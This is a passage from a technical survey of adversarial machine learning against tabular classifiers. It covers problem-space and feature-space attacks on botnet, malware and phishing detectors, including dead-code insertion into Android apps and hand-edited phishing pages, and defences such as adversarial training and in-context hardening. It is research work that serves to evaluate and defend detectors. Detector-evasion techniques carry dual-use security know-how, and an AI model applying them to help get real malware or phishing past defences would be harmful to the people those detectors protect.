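Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for a problem-space attack, which changes the object itself. The last column applies them to a botnet that adds traffic:

| Condition | Requirement | Botnet example |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | The attacker can make every change. | The botnet can open connections but can't delete the monitor's records. |
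| Preserved semantics | The object still does its job. | The infected computer still carries out its orders. |
| Plausibility | The object looks normal to a person who inspects it. | An analyst finds nothing odd about the new connections. |
| Robustness to preprocessing | Filters and clean-up steps don't undo the change. | A firewall lets the new connections through. |

No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so researchers use a set of tests to check whether a modified program preserves the original's semantics. They often need human judges to assess plausibility.

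Together, the four conditions determine the domain constraints $\Omega$ on the features, but they also include requirements that $\Omega$ may not express. For example, an altered program might need to be about as large as ordinary programs, even if file size isn't one of the classifier's features.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove two results about this relationship. The first is that a problem-space attack exists only if some vector satisfies $\Omega$ and fools the classifier. In theory, a tester who rules out every such vector can skip the harder search for an object. In practice, the rule list may contain false rules that real objects break, and the perturbation budget may exclude changes an attacker could easily make. Even a perfect feature-space search that finds no attack therefore doesn't rule out a real one.

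The second result gives a sufficient condition, which is that a feasible adversarial vector exists and the attacker can turn every feasible vector into an object. The second part is roughly true of images, where each pixel can change independently, but rarely of software. The condition is stricter than an attacker needs, because one realizable adversarial vector is enough. An attacker can also restrict the search to features they know how to set exactly.

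Pierazzi and colleagues attacked DREBIN, an Android malware detector that records which components an app contains. They took working pieces of code from benign apps, measured the side effects of each piece in a minimal test app, and then copied pieces into malicious apps. Some pieces contained a feature typical of benign apps but made an app look more malicious overall, so the attack discarded them.

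The attack had a 100% success rate against both DREBIN and a hardened version of it, excluding apps on which the code-analysis tool failed. The inserted code never runs, so the apps should keep their malicious behaviour, but the only practical check was installing and starting each app on an emulator.

### What FENCE's log records establish

FENCE addresses the first two conditions by adding connections and leaving the botnet's own traffic unchanged. It also converts its vectors into log records, such as the one for the 12 added connections on port 443. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) later checked FENCE's examples against the botnet constraints of Simonetto and colleagues. All of FENCE's examples satisfied the constraints, while none of PGD's did. FENCE therefore follows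 more of the domain's rules than its own paper showed.

A log record only describes traffic, so a complete test would send the connections over a network, log them with the monitor, recompute the features and run the classifier again. Chernikova and Oprea's network experiments use recorded traffic and don't include such a test, so the side effects are unknown.

The published record describes a TCP connection with 87 packets sent and none received, because FENCE assumes for simplicity that the outside server doesn't respond. Normally, a TCP server replies to open the connection and then acknowledges the data. Those replies would raise the counts of received packets, which are also inputs to the classifier but which FENCE leaves unchanged, so the features of real traffic would probably differ from those in the record.

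An attacker could send packets without opening a connection properly, but many firewalls would drop them. The same log excerpt does contain an original connection with 110 packets sent and none received, so the added record is believable as a log entry, though a network might not carry the traffic.

Timing is another open question. The connection lasts 432 seconds, but the classifier summarises traffic in one-minute windows. Zeek, the monitoring software in these experiments, normally records a connection when it ends. A live detector might therefore have classified the minute in which the connection began long before Zeek recorded it.

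### Editing real phishing pages

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested CaFA on 11 real, recent phishing pages from PhishTank, a public archive. Their own neural network recognised all 11 as phishing. For each page, they computed the features, ran an attack, and tried to edit the page's address and HTML by hand to match the resulting vector. They repeated this with several attacks and recorded which vectors they could implement and which failed to fool the network.

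With CaFA, the researchers got up to about 55% of the 11 pages past the network, which corresponds to 6 pages. With so few pages, a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 28% to 79%. The same researchers designed the attack, made the edits and judged the results, and they attacked their own model rather than a detector in use.

For one page, the address had to grow from 112 to 113 characters and contain 14 digits instead of 15, and the page had to include a function for sending information by email. The modified page looked the same and still worked, but the researchers had put the email function in code that never runs. A detector that removed such code during preprocessing would extract the original value of that feature and might catch the page.

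Comparing the attacks helps explain what makes a vector realizable. Enforcing types and ranges, such as requiring the length of an address to be a whole number, made some vectors usable immediately. Changing fewer features also helped, because different features may need different kinds of edit.

Correcting the vectors with mined constraints brought no further improvement. The constraints captured coarse rules, such as an address having no more digits than characters, but missed finer ones. For example, the share of empty links and the share of links to other sites can't add up to more than 100%. CaFA's constraints can't express such a sum directly because they never compare different features. The solver could therefore return a vector that satisfied all the mined constraints but matched no possible page.

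### Network records with impossible states

Silva and colleagues tested AURORA and showed what can happen when an attack ignores even basic rules. Their classifier, built from decision trees, uses four properties of a network connection: the bytes sent, the longest gap between the sender's packets, the protocol and the connection's state. Each possible state has its own column, which must contain 0 or 1.

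On 1,000 test records, an unconstrained attack changed 81.8% of the classifier's predictions, but it raised values in the state columns to as much as 247,739. Decision trees only compare values with cut-offs, so they can treat 247,739 the same as 1. After AURORA rounded the byte counts and kept one category per feature, the same type of attack changed 42.9% of the predictions.

AURORA's penalty for distant examples reduced the unconstrained attack's rate to 0.12% but left the constrained attack's rate unchanged. The 0.12% is 81.8% multiplied by a weight of about 0.0014, not the share of valid examples. The weight comes from a distance of 147 and a threshold of about 4.

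Testing a classifier only with unconstrained attacks can make it look much more robust than it is. In the worst case, the classifier scored 73 out of 100 for robustness against these attacks, but only 13 against attacks suited to tabular data.

The 42.9% doesn't measure realizability either. AURORA counts each change of category as a distance of 2, so the constrained attack's typical distance of 4 suggests that it often switched both the protocol and the state. To make those changes in real traffic, an attacker would have to run the connection over a different protocol and make both computers behave in a way that the monitor would log as the desired state. AURORA's checks would also accept a UDP connection with a state that only TCP can produce. Silva and colleagues didn't generate any traffic, and they suggest adding rules about dependencies between features in future work.

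### Comparing feature changes with edited malware

Dyrmishi and colleagues measured how closely feature-space attacks that take little compute resemble more realistic ones. The realistic attacks were FENCE for botnet traffic and AIMED for Windows malware. AIMED is a genetic algorithm that edits program files and runs each variant in an isolated environment to check that it still works.

They used two measures. Cosine similarity compares the directions in which two attacks move an input, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 a right angle. Aggressiveness is the distance that an attack moves an input, divided by the distance to the nearest genuine example that the classifier correctly places in the target class. These are the averages:

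| Data | Feature-space attack | Similarity to realistic attack | Aggressiveness | Aggressiveness of realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neris botnet | PGD | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Rbot botnet | PGD | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Virut botnet | PGD | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Malware | PGD | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |
| Malware | MoEvA2 without constraints | 0.39 | 0.01 | 42.26 |
| Malware | MoEvA2 | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |

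On botnet traffic, PGD and FENCE moved inputs in similar directions. On the Neris data, both made their largest change to the bytes sent on port 443. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe the two attacks as similarly aggressive, although FENCE moved inputs about four times as far on two of the three botnets. They chose FENCE, which is a feature-space attack like PGD, because they knew of no problem-space attack on botnet detectors. The botnet results therefore don't show how PGD compares with an attack on live traffic.

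The malware results do involve real objects, and there the feature-space attacks looked very different from AIMED. Adding constraints raised the share of MoEvA2's examples that satisfied the malware rules from 2% to 100%, but it didn't make them any more similar to AIMED's. Both versions changed only features that describe how often each byte value occurs. AIMED also changed many features related to imported functions, and it changed 266 features in every file. Changes that consistent may be side effects of its edits, although the study didn't test this.

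The gap in aggressiveness is less reliable. The published table lists a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 629.34 for MoEvA2, but a ratio that can't be negative can't have both values in a sample of this size. AIMED's standard deviation is listed as 0, so the two standard deviations are probably swapped. If so, a few extreme files account for much of AIMED's average of 42.26. MoEvA2 also had a distance limit of 0.1, which restricted how aggressive it could be.

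### Generality and validity

The case for feature-space attacks is that they carry over to new domains. Ben-Tov and colleagues know of no general method for generating problem-space attacks, and note that researchers keep building new attacks even for closely related domains. When Dyrmishi and colleagues looked for realistic attacks to study, they found them in few domains, and found public code in even fewer. By contrast, the feature-space attack CaFA needs a suitable dataset and a description of the features, and MoEvA2, another feature-space attack, needs a list of constraints.

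Feature-space attacks are also usually described as cheap, but this depends on the attack. Dyrmishi and colleagues report these average times per example:

| Data | PGD | Constrained feature-space attack | Problem-space attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 0.12 s | 0.95 s (FENCE) | – |
| Malware | 0.002 s | 36 s (MoEvA2) | 45.3 s (AIMED) |

On malware, MoEvA2 took about 80% as long as AIMED. It mainly saved engineering work, because it didn't need to edit program files or run dangerous programs in isolation.

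Problem-space attacks have the advantage of producing an actual object, so the features are consistent by construction. But the object may still be useless to the attacker. Pierazzi and colleagues note that an earlier Android attack had a high failure rate, possibly because its edits changed what the apps did.

Problem-space attacks also explore only the edits programmed into them. AIMED never adds imports of whole software libraries, although an attacker could. If AIMED fails against a classifier, another kind of edit might still succeed. A feature-space attack can search more widely, but someone then has to build an object with the features it found to confirm the result.

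A tester can therefore combine the two approaches, using a feature-space attack to find promising changes and then trying to make them in a sample of real objects, as Ben-Tov and colleagues did with their 11 pages. Recomputing each finished object's features would reveal the side effects, and rerunning the classifier would show whether the attack still worked despite them.

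## Defences by training and by added constraints

A defender can use adversarial examples to strengthen a classifier. In adversarial training, the defender attacks the classifier while training it and teaches it the correct labels of the altered inputs. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}\ \ell(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the loss under the worst perturbation in an allowed set $\Delta(x)$. In practice, an attack such as PGD approximates it. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to reduce that loss, averaged over the data.

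### Feasible or infeasible training examples

The defender can use plain PGD if $\Delta(x)$ contains every perturbation within the budget. PGD is fast but produces many impossible records. Restricting $\Delta(x)$ to perturbations that satisfy the domain constraints requires a slower attack. At the speeds that Dyrmishi and colleagues measured on malware, attacking 7,500 malicious files one at a time would take 15 seconds with PGD and 75 hours with MoEvA2.

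The fast option can leave a classifier vulnerable to feasible adversarial examples. In theory, a classifier that resists every perturbation within the budget also resists the feasible ones, but training only covers the examples that the attack finds. In the earlier example with two packet counts that must be equal, PGD always ends at 60 and 40. A classifier trained on that point could learn that unequal counts indicate a botnet and still misclassify the valid pair of 60 and 60.

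Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether training on unrealistic examples protects models against more realistic attacks. On botnet traffic, training on PGD's examples worked about as well against FENCE as training on FENCE's own examples. On malware, training on feature-space examples gave little protection against AIMED, which edits the program files. This fits their finding that PGD and FENCE move botnet inputs in similar directions, while feature-space attacks and AIMED change malware very differently. A defender could compare the directions on a small sample before running the slower attack at scale.

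### Training on feasible examples

Chernikova and Oprea trained their malicious-domain classifier on examples from FENCE's Projected attack at an L2 distance of 20. Training took 11 epochs of about seven hours each. FENCE's success rate at that distance fell from 98.3% to 16.5%, and the classifier's AUC was 0.89, compared with 0.87 after standard training. They tested the new classifier only with the attack used in training, so another attack might succeed more often.

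In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues used a simpler procedure. They generated valid adversarial examples from the training data and retrained the model with them. From each MoEvA2 population, they chose the example that the model misclassified most confidently. They then tested the retrained models with a budget four times as large as the one used to make the training examples. These are the valid success rates on the credit network:

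| Examples used for retraining | C-PGD attack | MoEvA2 attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.85% | 97.48% |
| C-PGD | 8.78% | 94.90% |
| MoEvA2 | 2.70% | 85.20% |
| MoEvA2, about three times as many | – | 82.00% |

The second and third rows use the same number of examples, made from the same loans, and all of the examples satisfy the constraints. The better result for MoEvA2 must therefore come from some other difference between the examples. Tripling the number of examples lowered MoEvA2's success rate by only another 3.2 percentage points.

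On the botnet network, retraining lowered MoEvA2's success rate from 100% to 0.8%, or about three of the 389 test inputs. That result comes from runs of 1,000 generations, and longer runs are needed because the undefended network also seemed robust in short ones. The credit data may be harder to defend because the credit network separates the two classes poorly even without an attack.

### Adding features that the attacker must keep consistent

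Simonetto and colleagues also proposed a defence that adds new features and new constraints. Each new feature combines two existing ones:

$$f_e=\big(f_1\ge\bar f_1\big)\oplus\big(f_2\ge\bar f_2\big),$$

where $\bar f_1$ and $\bar f_2$ are the averages in the training data. The symbol $\oplus$ means exclusive-or, so $f_e$ is 1 if exactly one of the two features is at or above its average and 0 otherwise. The new constraint requires $f_e$ to keep matching this formula. An attacker who moves one of the two features across its average must therefore also change $f_e$. Simonetto and colleagues chose exclusive-or because a gradient attack can't differentiate it.

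They paired only the most important mutable features and limited the number of pairs to less than a quarter of the number of original features. If the defence uses every pair among the chosen features, this limit allows 5 features and 10 pairs on the credit data, and 19 features and 171 pairs on the botnet data. The attacker knows the new features and constraints. These are MoEvA2's valid success rates, in percent:

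| Model and dataset | No defence | Retraining | Added constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, LCLD | 97.48 | 82.00 | 80.43 | 77.23 |
| Neural network, CTU-13 | 100 | 0.80 | 0 | – |
| Random forest, LCLD | 41.51 | 3.90 | 19.73 | 0.77 |
| Random forest, CTU-13 | 5.41 | 4.67 | 6.63 | 4.67 |
| Random forest, malware | 39.30 | 37.69 | 28.52 | 28.98 |
| Random forest, URL | 31.89 | 22.14 | 20.99 | 15.94 |

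Against the credit network, C-PGD's success rate fell from 9.85% to zero. Simonetto and colleagues report that added constraints did not noticeably reduce performance on unaltered data, and conclude that the defence is as effective as adversarial retraining.

### Whether the new constraints remove adversarial examples

The new constraints don't exclude any loan that was possible before. Every loan has exactly one correct value for each new feature, and a program can calculate it from the original features. In practice, the bank would do this itself, since an applicant enters an amount and an income, not their exclusive-or. If $e(x)$ computes the new features, the defended model is simply another classifier of the original ones:

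$$\tilde H(x)=H\big(x,e(x)\big).$$

An attacker can therefore search over only the original features and recompute the new ones after every change, as CAPGD's repair operator does for simple equations. This works even when the new features are computed by a non-differentiable function. MoEvA2 could do the same after each mutation and crossover, but its published version instead relies on random changes to make the new features consistent with the original ones.

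The results on the credit network suggest that this hindered the search. With added constraints, MoEvA2 still found a misclassified candidate for 93.33% of loans, but only 80.43% of loans had a candidate that was both misclassified and valid. The gap is 12.9 points, compared with 2.4 for the undefended network and 7.0 after retraining. Recomputing the new features would make many of the invalid candidates consistent, although some might then be classified correctly.

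The perturbation budget may have protected the models even more than the difficulty of the search. Suppose the average loan is 15,000 and an attacker raises an amount from 14,800 to 15,100. If amounts span 40,000, the rescaled change is 0.0075. But because the amount crosses the average, a new feature that pairs it with income must switch between 0 and 1. This moves the input a distance of 1, which exceeds the budget of 0.2 on the credit data.

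Using every pair makes this harder for the attacker. If $k$ of $n$ chosen features cross their averages, then $k(n-k)$ new features must switch. On the botnet data, moving one of the 19 features across its average switches 18 new features, which together contribute $\sqrt{18}$, or about 4.24, to the L2 distance and exceed the budget of 4. If the tests counted the new features in the distance, the attacker could not move any chosen feature across its average without moving all 19 across theirs.

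Under that measure, the defence removes adversarial examples because they no longer fit within the budget. But attacking the real system is no harder, because the borrower still only has to ask for 300 more and the bank calculates the rest. The 0% success rate on botnet traffic could therefore result largely from how the tests measured distance.

C-PGD's failure doesn't settle the matter either, because the 2021 version projects each repaired example back onto the perturbation budget, which can turn a repaired value of 1 into a fraction and break the constraint again. MoEvA2's lower success rates against random forests on three datasets can't be due to missing gradients, because MoEvA2 never uses gradients.

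The new features could still make a model more robust by changing what it learns. Testing this would require recomputing them after every change and measuring distance only on the original features. Simonetto and colleagues report no such experiment. Their later benchmark, *TabularBench*, covers only defences based on adversarial training and data augmentation, as they argue that other defences fail once attackers adapt to them.

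### CAA against networks trained on PGD examples

In their 2024 attack paper, Simonetto and colleagues trained five networks on examples from PGD and attacked them with CAA. Each cell gives the clean accuracy after adversarial training, then the robust accuracy with standard training and with adversarial training, in percent:

| Network | URL | LCLD | CTU-13 | WiDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 93.9 / 8.9 / 56.7 | 73.9 / 7.9 / 70.3 | 95.3 / 95.3 / 95.3 | 77.3 / 45.9 / 65.1 |
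| RLN | 95.2 / 10.8 / 56.2 | 69.5 / 0.0 / 63.0 | 97.3 / 94.0 / 97.1 | 78.0 / 60.9 / 66.6 |
| VIME | 93.4 / 49.5 / 69.8 | 65.5 / 2.4 / 10.4 | 95.1 / 40.8 / 94.0 | 72.1 / 50.3 / 52.1 |
| STG | 94.3 / 58.0 / 90.0 | 15.6 / 53.6 / 12.1 | 95.1 / 95.3 / 95.1 | 62.6 / 63.8 / 45.2 |
| TabNet | 99.5 / 11.0 / 91.8 | 0.0 / 0.4 / 0.0 | 0.2 / 0.0 / 0.2 | 98.4 / 5.3 / 58.4 |

On credit data, training on PGD's infeasible examples raised RLN's robust accuracy from zero to 63.0%, with no loss of clean accuracy; VIME's rose by only 8 points. RLN's gain was much larger than the gain from retraining on MoEvA2's feasible examples in 2021, but the networks, budgets and training procedures all differed, so the comparison doesn't show that infeasible examples are better.

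Adversarial training also sharply reduced some models' clean accuracy. On credit data, STG's fell from 66.4% to 15.6% and TabNet's fell to zero. These accuracies cover only the class that an attacker would start from, in this case loans that the borrower did not repay, so TabNet predicted repayment for all of them. In the botnet data, 99.3% of the records are benign, so a model that labelled everything benign would be 99.3% accurate overall while missing every attack.

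A network that labels every address as phishing would fail as a classifier but still have 100% clean and robust accuracy on phishing addresses. TabNet may have moved towards this kind of failure, since its clean accuracy rose to 99.5% on the phishing data and 98.4% on intensive-care patients. Reports of robust accuracy on one class need to include the false alarm rate on the other.

The botnet results again depend on a short search. Before adversarial training, RLN lost all its robustness when the search was longer, so 97.1% at the default setting is weak evidence that the training helped.

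### Training with synthetic data

*TabularBench* extends these experiments to more than 200 models by adding synthetic records to the training data. Five of its six methods use a generative model that learns the distribution of the real records. The sixth, Cutmix, takes two records of the same class and combines half of the features from each. Every training batch contains equal numbers of real and synthetic records, and adversarial training attacks half of the real records and half of the synthetic ones.

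Adding some form of synthetic data to adversarial training improved robustness to constrained attacks in 16 of 20 combinations of network and dataset. Cutmix was best in seven combinations, even though it can create impossible records by pairing the amount of one loan with the instalment of another. CTGAN, a generative model, gave the best clean accuracy on every dataset.

On phishing addresses, standard training with synthetic records from CTGAN could beat adversarial training without synthetic data. But in the 2024 attack paper, adding Cutmix to adversarial training lowered STG's robust accuracy on phishing addresses from 90.0% to 42.7%.

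Some of the best results in that paper also look suspicious. Three networks had a robust accuracy of 100% on the intensive-care data with CTGAN, although none of the five networks had recognised more than 80% of the same patients with standard training, even without an attack. The three networks may be predicting death for every patient.

In *TabularBench*, the correlation between clean and robust accuracy on credit data was 0.15 after standard training and 0.76 after adversarial training. Part of this increase may arise because robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so a network that loses most of its clean accuracy must also have low robust accuracy. For STG, TabTransformer and VIME, adversarial training with synthetic data produced a linear relation between robustness to unconstrained and constrained attacks. A fast unconstrained test is therefore a better guide to constrained robustness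 for these networks than for networks given standard training.

Synthetic data also helped against some stronger attacks. On phishing addresses, with a perturbation budget of 5 instead of 0.5, TabNet's robust accuracy stayed above 40% with synthetic data and fell to zero without it. However, *TabularBench* contains no attacks adapted to particular defences, which Simonetto and colleagues list as a limitation.

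### Hardening the context of a foundation model

Tabular foundation models offer another place to apply adversarial training, because they classify a new row by comparing it with labelled rows supplied as context. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* compares two defences for TabPFNv2 and TabICL. Adversarial fine-tuning updates the model's weights. Adversarial in-context learning (AICL) leaves the weights unchanged and alters the context:

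1. Split the context into five parts.
2. Attack the rows in one part, using the other four as context.
3. Replace those rows with the altered versions, keeping their correct labels.
4. Do the same for the other parts, and repeat the whole process for up to 20 rounds.

Each attack starts from the clean version of a row, so repeated changes can't add up to more than the budget. The defence uses a budget of 0.3, while the attacker has 0.5. These are the robust accuracies against CAA, in percent:

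| Model and defence | LCLD | URL | WiDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2, no defence | 9.0 | 25.2 | 30.8 |
| TabPFNv2, fine-tuning with CAA | 12.0 | 31.2 | 31.1 |
| TabPFNv2, AICL with CAPGD | 14.7 | 25.9 | 42.5 |
| TabPFNv2, AICL with CAA | 41.2 | 69.4 | 51.5 |
| TabICL, no defence | 10.2 | 20.2 | 30.5 |
| TabICL, fine-tuning with CAA | 20.4 | 22.6 | 32.2 |
| TabICL, AICL with CAPGD | 20.8 | 31.0 | 50.3 |
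| TabICL, AICL with CAA | 39.6 | 75.6 | 54.7 |

AICL with CAA was the best defence in every column for both models. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which takes both classes into account, fell by at most 2.6 points out of 100 on clean data, so the defence didn't work by labelling everything malicious. Fine-tuning may have been at a disadvantage in this comparison, since its learning rate of one millionth allows only small changes to the weights.

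The defence's effect depended heavily on the attack used in training. After AICL with CAPGD, TabPFNv2's robust accuracy on phishing addresses was 94.7% against CAPGD but only 25.9% against CAA, almost the same as with no defence. FENCE had a 16.5% success rate against a classifier trained on FENCE's own examples, but other attacks may likewise succeed more often.

The study includes a proof that AICL converges under five assumptions about the model and the data. Convergence means that the context eventually stops changing, not that the resulting model is robust. The algorithm fills the context with successful attacks and relies on the model to make better predictions from them, rather than directly searching for the context that minimises the worst-case loss.

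On all three datasets, the best PGD-trained network was still more robust than either foundation model with AICL, by 29 points on credit data, 16 on phishing addresses and 12 on intensive-care data. But a different network was best on each, and STG and TabNet collapsed on the credit data. By contrast, AICL with CAA improved both foundation models on every dataset.
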